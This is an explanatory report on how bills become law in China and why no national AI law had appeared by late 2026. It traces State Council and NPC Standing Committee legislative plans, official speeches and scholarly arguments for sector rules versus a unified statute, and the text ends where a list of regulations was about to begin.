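# China's path to a national AI law before and after May 2026

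## How does a bill become a national law in China, and what do legislative plans promise?

China regulates artificial intelligence through many separate rules but has no single national AI law. In 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, put a draft AI law on its yearly list of planned bills. No official draft has appeared since, and in May 2026 the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" on AI, meaning one statute for AI as a whole. According to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), the country still had no such law on 4 November 2026. Whether the government broke a promise or had promised very little depends on how bills become law in China and on what a legislative plan is.

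### Who issues what

In China, laws rank directly below the constitution. The National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, meets once a year for about ten days and passes a few important laws. Its Standing Committee, a permanent body of around 170 members that meets about every two months, passes the vast majority, according to the *FAQs* of NPC Observer, a website that tracks the legislature. The State Council issues administrative regulations, which rank one step below laws. Ministries and central agencies issue departmental rules. The people's congresses of provinces and larger cities, and their standing committees, issue local regulations.

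Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), laws override administrative regulations, which override both departmental rules and local regulations. Departmental rules and local regulations have no fixed order between them. If they conflict and it is unclear which applies, the State Council may decide to apply the local regulation. If it favours the departmental rule, it must refer the question to the Congress' Standing Committee.

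Most rules written specifically for AI rank low in China's legal hierarchy, which limits what they can do. In an interview in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026), the legal scholar Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences pointed to departmental rules on recommendation algorithms, generative AI and "deep synthesis" (synthetic images, sound and video). He also named a set of provisions that rank higher, the AI provisions that legislators recently added to the Cybersecurity Law. A departmental rule may not reduce anyone's rights or add to anyone's duties unless a law or a State Council measure provides a basis for it, and only a law can define a crime or restrict personal freedom. When a subject falls to several ministries, they must issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation.

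A national AI law could therefore create duties and penalties that ministries cannot create on their own. Provinces may legislate first where no national law exists, but a later national law would void any provincial provisions that conflict with it. Zhi wanted some existing requirements, such as algorithm filing and safety assessment, moved from departmental rules to higher-ranking legislation to strengthen their authority and enforcement.

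### From the ministry to the vote

Several bodies can submit a bill to the Standing Committee, including the State Council, the Supreme People's Court, the NPC's own special committees and any ten Standing Committee members acting together. The State Council is one of the most active, submitting 60 bills between 2021 and 2025, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, a report on a government press conference. The AI law in the 2023 plan was to be a State Council bill, so the State Council's process is the relevant one.

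A bill begins when one or more ministries write a draft. The central bank and three financial regulators, for example, drafted the finance bill now before the legislature. Drafting can take years, with repeated consultation among government bodies and companies. If a law is "of a comprehensive or fundamental nature", the Legislation Law allows the legislature's own committees or staff to organise the drafting, which could matter for AI. Drafters may also bring in outside experts or commission a university to write a text.

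The draft then goes to the Ministry of Justice, which serves as the State Council's legal department. Under the Legislation Law, the body drafting an administrative regulation gives the ministry its text, an explanation and the dissenting views on the main issues, and the ministry sends the State Council a revised draft with a report. The ministry also reviews bills. 齐 (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, in *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目*, that the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects by mid-September 2026. The finance and road traffic bills had by then gone on to the Standing Committee. Sometimes the ministry drafts bills itself, as it did with the revision of the Arbitration Law.

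Next, the State Council has to approve a government bill at an executive meeting before the bill can go to the legislature. The council discussed and provisionally approved the central bank bill at such a meeting on 21 May 2026, according to *China's 2026 legislative work plan* (2026), a review of the plans by the law firm ADVANT Nctm.

The public may not have seen a draft by this point. Ministries sometimes publish one for comment before submitting it, and the finance bill's drafters did so on 20 March 2026, but they don't have to. Publication becomes the default only after a bill's first reading. The absence of a public AI draft is therefore good evidence that no AI bill has had a first reading, but weak evidence about whether the government has a draft internally.

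Within the Standing Committee, a small leadership group called the Council of Chairpersons controls the agenda. It decides when a bill comes up, and it can advise the sponsor to go away and revise a bill with major problems. The normal course is three readings at three separate meetings:

- At the first reading the sponsor explains the bill, and members discuss it in small groups. The text then goes out for public comment for at least 30 days, unless the Council of Chairpersons decides otherwise.
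- At the second, members hear a report on the revisions and main issues from the NPC's Constitution and Law Committee, which works through the comments with the Standing Committee's legal staff.
- At the third, the same committee reports on the results of its review, and members discuss the revised text before voting.

A bill passes if a majority of all members, not just those present, vote for it. China's president, who has no veto, then signs it into law.

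A bill can pass after two readings if the parties broadly agree, or after one in an emergency or if it is a narrow bill or an amendment on which there is broad agreement. Few bills go past three readings. NPC Observer's *Term Review* (2023) counted four out of 110 in the legislature's 2018–2023 term. In an older, extreme case, the Standing Committee reviewed the property law seven times before the full NPC took it up (Wan, *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, 2026). If disagreement over whether a law is needed or feasible stalls a bill for two years, the Council of Chairpersons may end its review.

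Bills are hardly ever defeated outright. NPC Observer has identified one bill in the Standing Committee's history that failed to win a majority, an amendment to the Highway Law, and four others that members shelved indefinitely. A bill that reaches a first reading will almost certainly become law, usually within 6 to 14 months, though it can change a good deal between readings. The 2016 law on foreign non-governmental organisations, for example, was much milder than its earlier drafts. For a subject like AI, the harder stage comes before the first reading, when ministries and the Communist Party's leadership decide whether to have a bill at all.

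The Party is involved at every stage. The Legislation Law places all lawmaking under its leadership, and in its 2026 plan the Standing Committee promised to report to the Party Central Committee on major legislative matters that the Central Committee has set and on major problems that arise during lawmaking. According to NPC Observer, the Standing Committee is unlikely to deviate from whatever the Party leadership decides.

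### Three kinds of plan

A legislative plan is a list of bills that the authorities mean to work on. The Standing Committee issues a five-year plan and a yearly plan, and the State Council issues its own yearly plan. The Justice Ministry drafts the State Council's plan and has to coordinate it with the Standing Committee's two.

The current five-year plan, which NPC Observer (2023) translated in full, came out on 7 September 2023 and covers the term that ends in March 2028. It sorts projects into three categories by how ready they are. Category I holds 79 bills for which conditions are "relatively ripe" and which the sponsors plan to submit within the term. Category II holds 51 bills that the drafters should work on without delay and submit once conditions ripen. The plan names a body responsible for each of these 130 bills. Category III lists about a dozen areas that need more study, including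 data ownership and internet governance, but no bill titles. AI appears outside the three lists, in a paragraph at the end of Category I that leaves room for whatever further legislation the Party leadership's decisions may require.

The NPC Standing Committee's yearly plan is more concrete. *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for continued review, 19 for first review, and a group of preparatory projects. The relevant bodies are to research and draft these projects, which may or may not come up for review that year. The preparatory group includes 22 named laws to write or amend and four subject areas without titles, one of which is AI.

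The State Council's yearly plan covers the bills it will send to the Standing Committee and the administrative regulations it will issue itself. The 2026 plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), lists 14 bills to submit, 28 preparatory bills, and 24 regulations to write or revise. It also lists further preparatory regulations and includes an open-ended item for anything else the Party and the State Council may assign. The promise on AI is in the plan's preface, outside these lists.

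Each of the 14 bills to be submitted has a drafting ministry listed beside it, but none of the 28 preparatory bills does. The same was true when the AI law first appeared. The State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), the annex with that year's projects, lists 17 bills with drafters and 34 preparatory bills without. The AI law was among the 34, so even the plan's most definite listing of it did not publicly make any ministry responsible for drafting it.

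Plans also carry political approval. According to techieray (2026) in *Ctrl+AI+Reg*, a newsletter on AI regulation, the five-year plan needs the consent of the Party's central leadership, and the Party Central Committee approved the State Council's plan for 2026. A mention of AI in such a plan therefore reflects more than one ministry's preference. But the leadership has approved a priority, not the text of a law, and serious disputes over the text go back to it later.

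The Standing Committee's annual legislative plan follows a fairly regular calendar. The Council of Chairpersons approved the 2026 plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026. It was published on 11 May, the same day as the State Council's plan, according to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026). The 2023 plan followed the same course, with approval in December 2022, a final version on 14 April and release on 29 May, according to NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023). Because plans are published so late, they can include bills that have already passed, as had three of the 15 bills listed for continued review in 2026. On this pattern, the 2027 plan would be approved in principle in December 2026 and published around May 2027.

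### What a place on a plan is worth

According to NPC Observer, the five-year legislative plans "are not binding, but are merely guidelines", and the Standing Committee adjusts its agenda as it goes. The yearly plans are also flexible because they include open-ended items. The Justice Ministry must check how ministries are carrying out the State Council's plan, which puts some pressure on a ministry listed beside a bill, but the Legislation Law sets no penalty for missing a target.

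In practice, the top tier is still a good guide. Of the 16 bills that the State Council planned to submit in 2025, only four were still pending and carried over into the 2026 plan, by ADVANT Nctm's count. The firm also found that some regulations on the preparatory list passed in 2025, as did a few that were not in the plan at all, such as the change that created a visa for young foreign scientists and engineers. A law can therefore pass without being listed, although these examples are all State Council regulations, which don't need a vote in the legislature.

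The record for preparatory projects is much more mixed. NPC Observer (2024) describes them as bills that will most likely pass eventually but are unlikely to come before the Standing Committee that year. The 34 preparatory bills of 2023 fit this description. Amendments to the accounting and statistics laws had their first readings in April 2024, and the NPC has since passed the law on national development planning. The road traffic bill did not reach the Standing Committee until 2026, and the telecommunications, pharmacists and railway bills were still preparatory that year.

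The finance bill is a closer comparison because it is also a new, comprehensive statute in a field with several regulators. The Standing Committee's 2024 plan listed it as a subject for research, not as a titled project, in the same sentence as the "healthy development of artificial intelligence". By September 2026, the finance bill had a published draft and had gone to the Standing Committee, while AI legislation was still a preparatory project.

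## What did official plans say about an AI law from 2017 to 2025?

Among the main official plans from 2017 to August 2025, only the State Council's plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a bill called the AI law, both times as a preparatory project. Elsewhere the government, the legislature and the Communist Party used looser phrases, such as AI "laws and regulations" or the "healthy development" of AI. Those phrases could mean a single AI statute or a few amendments to existing laws.

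### Legal targets in the 2017 strategy

China's long-term AI strategy is the State Council's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), which came out on 20 July 2017. The council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and it set interim goals for 2020 and 2025. Each stage had a target for the size of the core AI industry and another for the rules around it:

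- By 2020, more than 150 billion yuan, with the first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some areas".
- By 2025, more than 400 billion yuan, with an initial system of AI laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks.
- By 2030, more than one trillion yuan, with "more comprehensive" laws and regulations.

None of this requires a single AI law. "Laws and regulations" is a stock phrase in Chinese policy documents that covers State Council regulations as well as statutes. In Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023), Li Zonghui, who helps run an institute for AI law in Nanjing, nevertheless traced the idea of a national AI law to this strategy. That is a fair reading of the strategy's direction, but the State Council had committed only to a body of rules, in whatever form.

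The legal targets, unlike the industry targets, are not numerical, so officials could plausibly say that they met the 2025 legal target without an AI law. By then several departmental rules on AI were in force, and Shenzhen had its own regulation on the AI industry, the first by any local legislature.

### The 2023 bill and how newspapers misread it

The AI law first appeared as a titled bill on 6 June 2023, when the State Council published its legislative plan for the year. The annex lists 17 top-tier bills that the State Council "intends to submit" (拟提请) and 34 preparatory bills that it only "prepares to submit" (预备提请). The draft AI law is 25th among the preparatory bills.

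Some newspapers treated the preparatory bills as if they were due that year. Two days after the plan came out, the state-run Global Times reported, citing the State Council, that a draft AI law "will be submitted" to the Standing Committee in 2023. In the South China Morning Post report *China to draw up AI regulation in 2023*, Feng (2023) likewise expected a draft to be ready for lawmakers within the year. Feng counted the AI law among "more than 50 measures up for review", a figure that shows the source of the mistake, since adding the 34 preparatory bills to the 17 due for submission gives 51.

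Other accounts from the same week were more accurate. Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023) reported that the State Council was preparing a draft and that the timeline was unclear. The government's English summary on gov.cn (2023) mentioned the 17 bills but not AI.

The legislature did not schedule an AI bill for 2023 either. The Standing Committee's plan, which came out a week before the State Council's, scheduled 35 bills for review. Among the new ones, NPC Observer found only one truly novel project, a law on patriotic education. The ten new laws on the committee's reserve list included telecommunications and cybercrime, but not AI. The legislature can take up a reserve project early, as it had recently done with the revision of the Counterespionage Law, so an AI bill in 2023 was possible, but neither body had announced one.

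The misreading continued into the next year. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024), an entry in the law firm's policy tracker, said that the State Council would submit the draft in 2024. The State Council had said publicly only that it was preparing a bill. Because reports like these gave deadlines that the government had never set, the law looked late when no draft arrived.

### The legislature's own phrase

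In September 2023, three months after the State Council listed the AI law by name, the Standing Committee published a five-year plan that did not list it. The plan mentions AI only in the open-ended paragraph at the end of Category I. In NPC Observer's translation, that paragraph lets the legislature "formulate, modify, repeal, or interpret" laws "at the appropriate time" to advance "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", among other purposes.

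The omission looks deliberate when the five-year plan is compared with the State Council's list from June. The plan's 130 projects include all of the other 33 preparatory bills on that list, a few of them under a new name or as part of a related bill, but not the AI law. The legislature did include a law to promote the digital economy in Category II.

AI's rank in the five-year plan is therefore hard to judge. The paragraph on AI is in Category I, the top category, and ties AI to the Party leadership's decisions, which suggests importance. But it contains no bill title and assigns no one to draft a bill, and the legislature could act on it by amending an existing law. Legislators have done so to some extent, since the last numbered project in Category I is a change to the Cybersecurity Law, to which they later added AI provisions.

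The two bodies kept to their different wordings in 2024, when their plans came out a day apart. On 8 May the Standing Committee again wrote of "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (translation by NPC Observer, 2024) without giving the title of a law. This time it listed AI among the preparatory projects and told unnamed bodies to get on with research and drafting. That was firmer than the five-year plan, which had no instruction to draft anything.

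On 9 May the State Council published its 2024 plan, with 21 bills to submit. The bills it was preparing to submit included the draft AI law and a revision of the Trademark Law, according to Wininger's *China's State Council Releases 2024 Legislative Work Plan* (2024). Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, confirmed that the AI law was a preparatory project for the second year running. As in 2023, the official English summary, gov.cn's *China to step up legislation for 2024* (2024), gave the number of bills due for submission but did not mention AI.

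On 11 July 2024, Wang Hongyu, who directed the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission (its legal staff), told a conference in Beijing what work on AI legislation might involve. According to Geopolitechs, Wang wanted to begin by interpreting existing law flexibly, for example on whether developers may train models on copyrighted works. Local governments or the State Council could make rules first for particular uses of AI, as they had for connected vehicles. The legislature could pass short, narrow laws or amend old ones where industry urgently needed legal clarity.

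Wang expected a general AI law to deal with basic issues common to the whole field. It would have to fit with the laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. But most of the steps Wang described don't need such a law. Geopolitechs concluded that China would not enact one for at least two or three years, a forecast that has held so far.

A week after the speech, the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the direction of economic and institutional reform. Its decision called for a system of AI safety supervision and for better ways to develop and manage generative AI. It ordered other new statutes by name, including a finance law and a law to promote the private economy, but did not call for an AI law. The State Council built its next legislative plan around the plenum's instructions, so an AI law started at a disadvantage.

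### How the title disappeared in 2025

The legislature's position on an AI law barely changed in 2025. In March the Standing Committee told the full NPC that it would intensify research on legislation for AI, the digital economy and big data, according to China Daily. The Standing Committee's 2025 plan, finalised on 18 April, put AI's "healthy development" at the end of the preparatory projects and repeated the instruction to proceed with research and drafting. The comprehensive finance law, which had shared a sentence with AI in 2024, advanced further and was now a titled bill due for its first review.

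On 25 April President Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking group. He called for faster work on AI laws and regulations, together with policies, application standards and ethical guidelines. This gave AI rules strong political backing, but his wording was close to that of the 2017 strategy, and he neither set a date nor called for a single, unified AI law.

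In 2024, the AI law and the Trademark Law revision were both preparatory bills in the State Council's annual legislative plan. The plan for 2025, issued that May, moved the Trademark Law revision up to the bills to submit and no longer listed the AI law. The annex to *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025) has 16 bills to submit and 25 preparatory bills, and the AI law is in neither group.

However, AI is still in the main text, where the paragraph on science, education and culture ends with a promise to "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作). The State Council used the same wording for only one other subject, outbound investment, which was also missing from the annex. Both ranked above the unnamed projects that the council told ministries to keep studying. But neither had a bill title any longer, and the council did not say it was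 preparing to submit a bill on either.

Observers interpreted this change differently. The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the law "did not advance on the priority ladder", which implies that it had kept its place. The legal directory Chambers described a shift from planning a standalone law to promoting AI's healthy development within the existing legal system. Someone who checked only the annex would conclude that the State Council had dropped the law.

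The fate of the other preparatory bills from 2023 helps to settle the question. By May 2025, 31 of the original 34 were still visibly on their way or had already passed:

| Position by May 2025 | Number of bills |
|---|---|
| On the State Council's list of bills to submit | 10 |
| Still preparatory in the State Council's plan | 13 |
| Already before the legislature, or passed | 6 |
| On the Standing Committee's list for first review | 2 |
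| Not listed as a titled bill in either plan | 3 |

The last three were the AI law, the pharmacists law and an amendment on animal and plant quarantine. Losing its title was therefore unusual for a bill, and it was a real step down for the AI law in the State Council's plan. Trivium China's description fits the Standing Committee's plan better, because AI kept its place there.

A project can continue even if a plan omits its title, though. The pharmacists bill was a preparatory project again in 2026. AI was also better placed than the other two because both 2025 plans still included it as a subject for legislation. The published State Council plan is marked as abridged, which is another reason not to put too much weight on its omissions.

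The evidence for a pivot is weaker. The Standing Committee had used the phrase "healthy development" since September 2023, so it was not a new policy in 2025. In 2024, the Standing Committee's plan used that phrase while the State Council's plan listed the AI law by name. In 2025, the State Council replaced its wording with the Standing Committee's, which left open whether there would be a single law.

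The State Council returned to AI legislation in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a policy for spreading AI through the economy and public services, released on 26 August. Under a heading on policy and regulation, the council promised to refine AI-related laws, regulations and ethical codes and to "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI". The same passage covers state investment, public procurement, and the security assessment and filing of AI systems. The council set targets of more than 70% penetration of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it set no date for legislation.

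### What NPC delegates asked for

Delegates to the full NPC can propose their own bills, and some have repeatedly proposed an AI law. On 17 June 2025 the newspaper Legal Daily put several of these proposals on its front page, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Digital Policy Alert's *National People's Congress announced motion for development of Artificial Intelligence Law* (2025) summarises one proposal as supporting innovation through state funding and favourable financial policies, which would have made the law as much a way to promote the industry as to regulate it.

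Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology policy, lists the proposal as "under deliberation", which makes it sound further along than it was. Delegates' bills, of which there were 268 in 2025, go to one of the NPC's ten special committees. The committee typically collects the views of the ministries concerned and reports at the end of the year, which does not amount to a first reading in the Standing Committee.

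The committees' answers on AI revealed little. NPC Observer covered AI in its round-ups of the replies to earlier bills, *Update on Legislative Proposals Introduced by NPC Delegates in 2023* (2024) and *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2024 Legislative Proposals* (2025). Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*, a later issue of the same newsletter, left out the AI law because the 2025 reports contained no meaningful update on it.

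Replies to other proposals in 2025 show how detailed a committee's response can be. The agriculture committee found an agricultural insurance law necessary and promised to push for farm legislation in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan. A proposed law to promote the "low-altitude economy", meaning drones and other aircraft that fly below 1,000 metres, received less support. Regulators agreed with the delegates "in principle" but thought the industry was still too immature, and the committee recommended more research.

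Even an unenthusiastic reply doesn't reliably predict what comes next, since in 2026 the government promised to speed up work on low-altitude legislation as well as on AI. The delegates' bills show steady demand within the NPC for an AI law, but they are very little help in predicting when the government will produce one.

### The wording year by year

The phrases below are translated into English. The third column gives the wording relevant to AI legislation, and the fourth shows where it appears in the document.

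| Year | Document | Phrase | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | State Council, AI development plan | "AI ethical norms, policies, and regulations in some areas" | Target for 2020 |
| 2017 | Same plan | "initial establishment of AI laws and regulations" | Target for 2025 |
| 2017 | Same plan | "more comprehensive AI laws and regulations" | Target for 2030 |
| June 2023 | State Council, yearly plan | "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory project, with a title |
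| September 2023 | Standing Committee, five-year plan, translated by NPC Observer | "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Closing paragraph of Category I, no title |
| May 2024 | Standing Committee, yearly plan | "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory project, no title |
| May 2024 | State Council, yearly plan, summarised by Wininger | "draft Artificial Intelligence Law" | Preparatory project, with a title |
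| July 2024 | Party Central Committee, Third Plenum decision | "establish an AI safety supervision system" | Party decision, no AI law |
| April 2025 | Standing Committee, yearly plan | "the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Preparatory project, no title |
| April 2025 | Xi Jinping, Politburo study session | "formulate and improve relevant laws and regulations" | Leader's instruction, no date |
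| May 2025 | State Council, yearly plan | "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence" | Main text only, not in the annex |
| August 2025 | State Council, "AI Plus" opinions | "advance legislative work related to the healthy development of AI" | Policy document, no date |

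## Why did no official draft appear?

The Chinese government has not publicly explained why it never released a draft AI law. Officials, scholars and outside observers have suggested or implied five reasons. The technology may have been changing too fast for a statute, or leaders may have put growth and competition with the United States first. The European Union's AI Act may have looked like a mistake to avoid, and agencies may have disagreed over who would regulate. Narrower rules also already covered much of what a national law would. The evidence is strongest for a preference for narrow rules combined with the priority on growth, because an official on the legislature's legal staff publicly described that approach.

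The State Council listed the AI law in 2023 and 2024, dropped its title in 2025 and promised faster work in May 2026. Two months earlier, Justice Minister He Rong spoke only of accelerating research on AI legislation, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). The Justice Ministry reviews government bills, so the minister's wording suggests that no text was close to ready.

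### Wang Hongyu's speech

The fullest official account is the July 2024 speech by Wang Hongyu of the Legislative Affairs Commission, who preferred flexible interpretation and narrow rules as first steps. His reasons were mostly about development. According to Geopolitechs (2024), Wang accepted that AI raised problems of intellectual property, liability, data protection and ethics, but warned against exaggerating them because too much concern for safety could slow the technology and make China lose its competitive position. He summed this up as "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展就是最大的不安全) and referred repeatedly to competition between major powers.

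Wang also brought up Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865, which required someone to walk ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle. Critics often blame that law for holding back the British car industry. But Wang did suggest changing the criminal law to deal with serious abuses of AI.

It is uncertain how far Wang spoke for the legislature. Geopolitechs treated the speech as the institution's view because the commission must approve such appearances. It described Wang as director of the commission's research office, while MLex's *Top Chinese legislative official calls for cautious, phased approach to AI law* (2024) gave Wang the lower rank of division chief. Either way, Wang described how to approach AI legislation and did not announce that the legislature had postponed a bill.

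The approach outlasted the bill's title. Wang developed the speech into an article for the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* in April 2026, three weeks before the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation. The article had some new priorities but kept to the earlier thinking, according to MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026).

### Was the technology moving too fast?

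A statute is hard to change, so lawmakers may not want to pass one for a technology they don't yet understand. Fudan University's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026) makes this argument and suggests that a new technology's broader effects may take ten years to become visible. It recommends "moving fast in small steps".

Even defining AI is difficult. In the 2024 journal forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性*, Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues discussed whether China needed an AI law. One contributor, Han Xuzhi, noted that a common definition of AI, the science of simulating intelligent human behaviour with computers, could cover many ordinary automated systems. Another, Zheng Zhifeng, pointed out that an AI law would span public and private law and that lawyers did not yet agree on its basic categories.

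But neither concluded that China should wait. Han proposed a narrower definition, based on what a system is for and what it does. Zheng wanted a law that left disputed subjects, such as property rights in data, to later legislation. Zheng argued that even China's Civil Code, whose subject is far more settled, has many such gaps. In the same forum, Zhao Jingwu and Zhou Ruijue thought that the risks of generative AI had become fairly stable and easy to classify, even after the release of more powerful models.

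The speed of AI development doesn't explain the timing very well either. AI was already advancing quickly when the State Council first listed the law, and it had not slowed down when the government promised faster work in 2026. Technical uncertainty probably made drafting harder, but it can't by itself explain why the bill was added to the list and later dropped.

### Growth and competition with the United States

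Zhang Linghan had already used Wang's phrase about development and insecurity in the 2024 forum, citing a *People's Daily* report on Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business representatives in June 2023. The priority on growth therefore goes back to the month in which the State Council first listed the AI law.

That priority has since become more prominent. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on China's plan for 2026–2030, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Chorzempa found that the plan, like the US government's AI Action Plan, treats AI as crucial to strategic competition and repeatedly calls for faster development. Another contributor, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society, linked the plan's emphasis on self-reliance to US restrictions on chip exports. According to IAPP's *China releases AI Plus plan, rolls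 out AI labeling law*, the AI Plus policy of August 2025 also put adoption first.

All this gives leaders a reason to avoid a strict law, but not necessarily to avoid legislating at all. Cheng Ying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, argued in the 2024 forum that developers needed legislation to get better training data. They relied mostly on foreign open datasets, partly because copyright limited their access to good Chinese collections such as the academic database CNKI. Cheng wanted an AI law to define when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use. Wang also wanted to help the industry, but thought that courts or legislators could deal with the same problem by interpreting existing law.

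### The EU AI Act as a warning

The EU passed its AI Act in March 2024, four months before Wang's speech. Wang compared the American, European and Chinese approaches at length and warned against blindly following other countries. In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reports a common criticism that the EU Act's strict risk tiers make it harder for small firms to enter the market. Wang Yi also reports criticism that the looser American approach allows misuse of data and algorithmic discrimination.

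But Chinese scholars also borrowed from the Act. Cheng approved of how it places most duties on high-risk systems and reduces testing fees for small companies. In *人工智能立法：欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) drew lessons from it for a Chinese law, but warned that too broad an idea of security could harm innovation.

The State Council listed its own AI bill again two months after the EU passed its AI Act, so the Act did not immediately deter it. Second thoughts could still have played a part in 2025, but there is no direct evidence of this. Europe's example probably affected Chinese views on what a law should contain more than views on whether to have one.

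### Disagreement between agencies

A single AI law would affect many agencies. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, as the main authority on AI. The industry ministry promotes AI and helps set standards. The market regulator handles competition and consumer protection, and the police handle fraud and other crimes. The planning agency, the science ministry and the health and financial regulators also have roles. A comprehensive law would have to divide powers among them or put one in charge.

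Scholars saw unclear regulatory responsibility as a problem well before 2026. In the 2024 forum, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for one lead authority, to avoid having many bodies supervise the same thing, which Chinese officials call "nine dragons managing the waters". Xu and Zhang listed an unclear regulator among five weaknesses in Chinese AI legislation. Cheng wanted clearer arrangements for reviews but advised leaving room for later changes to the agencies.

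None of these scholars blamed the missing draft on a dispute between agencies. Such a dispute over AI is plausible, given how much power a lead agency could gain, but it remains a guess. The lack of a named drafting ministry is not evidence of one, since preparatory bills normally had none, and the finance bill shows that several regulators can agree on a text.

### Sector rules first, a unified law later

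Zhi Zhenfeng defended the existing order of work in the July 2026 interview with Legal Daily. In Zhi's account, China makes rules for particular fields first and will write a unified AI law when conditions are ripe. Zhi gave three reasons for this:

- Short, narrow legislation has a good record of dealing with practical problems.
- AI's uses differ so much that rules for each field can be more precise, whereas a law covering everything may end up as a set of vague principles.
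- Court cases, local legislation and experimental rules give the authors of a later national law experience to draw on.

Zhi also set three tests for when China would be ready for a national AI law. Lawmakers must understand how AI itself develops, know enough about its uses and the industry to decide what to regulate and how strictly, and have a firm grasp of existing AI rules and how regulators apply them.

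These tests are sensible, but Zhi gave no threshold for any of them, so the government could reasonably declare them met now or in several years. Understanding existing regulation should be the easiest test to meet, because the CAC has been applying its algorithm rules since 2022. Understanding how AI develops is much harder, and the government might never legislate if it waited for certainty about that.

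Dai Xin, a law professor at Peking University who took part in the same interview, said narrow rules came easily because regulators could reuse methods they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, makes a more theoretical argument against early, strict and comprehensive regulation. It argues that public anxiety leads people to treat AI as uniform and overlook differences in capability and use.

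Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, described a similar pattern in the DigiChina forum. Under "trigger-based regulation", a term in the new five-year plan, regulators let a technology develop and step in quickly when concrete risks appear. They often put off sweeping legislation until problems are widespread and politically important. Zhang sees this pattern in China's early treatment of internet companies and now in its treatment of generative AI.

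The plan also calls for "sandbox regulation", in which the state acts first because a technology cannot otherwise leave the laboratory. Driverless cars are Zhang's main example, since they need rules on liability and insurance as well as permission to use public roads. Robotaxis had spread to more than 20 Chinese cities by early 2026, while only six American cities had allowed commercial service.

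Together these ideas explain fairly well why a road traffic bill with a chapter on driverless cars reached the legislature before an AI law did. Carmakers could not expand without changes to traffic law, while chatbot companies could launch products under existing rules. Zhang acknowledges that under trigger-based regulation, companies may enjoy years of tolerance and then face a sudden change, as they did in China's earlier crackdown on technology firms. Such regulation is also hard to predict, because nobody outside the government knows in advance what will count as a trigger.

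### The case against waiting

By May 2024, most Chinese scholars in the field wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims and rules, according to the editor's note to the journal forum. Their main complaint was that the existing rules were scattered and weak. Zhou Hui wrote that the rules' low legal rank limited what they could cover and what regulators could do. Wang Yi argued in 2026 that AI provisions without a common purpose left some activities unregulated and subjected others to duplicate supervision.

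Companies had a similar complaint. Cheng reported that firms struggled to understand how the assessment of large models related to reviews of scientific ethics, and that the two partly overlapped. Smaller firms often knew little about the rules, so Cheng feared that giving every firm the same duties would favour large companies. Critics of the EU Act had almost the same worry. Small firms face this burden even without a comprehensive law.

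Liability is the hardest issue to leave to separate rules. An AI product may depend on a data supplier, a model developer, a company that adapts the model and a platform that distributes it. Cheng thought Chinese rules placed too much responsibility on the company offering the service, which may have little control over the underlying model.

Courts have begun to fill this gap. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that an AI platform could share liability for copyright infringement if it profited from the infringement and failed to take reasonable precautions, according to Legal 500. The Hangzhou Internet Court has also ruled in China's first case about an AI "hallucination", a false statement generated by a model. Xinhua's *China to refine AI-related legal framework* (2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court plans more guidance on AI-generated content and data rights between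 2026 and 2030.

These cases support Wang Hongyu's view that existing law can cover many AI problems. But courts act after someone has suffered harm and sued, and they can't design a licensing system or set up a regulator. Wang, Zhu and colleagues take a middle position in *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China*. They describe China's AI laws as fragmented but still recommend legislating in phases, with local trials and sector rules leading to national standards.

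### What China built meanwhile

The CAC took the lead on most of the AI rules that China issued before 2026. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law firm's guide, and Legal 500 describe the main ones:

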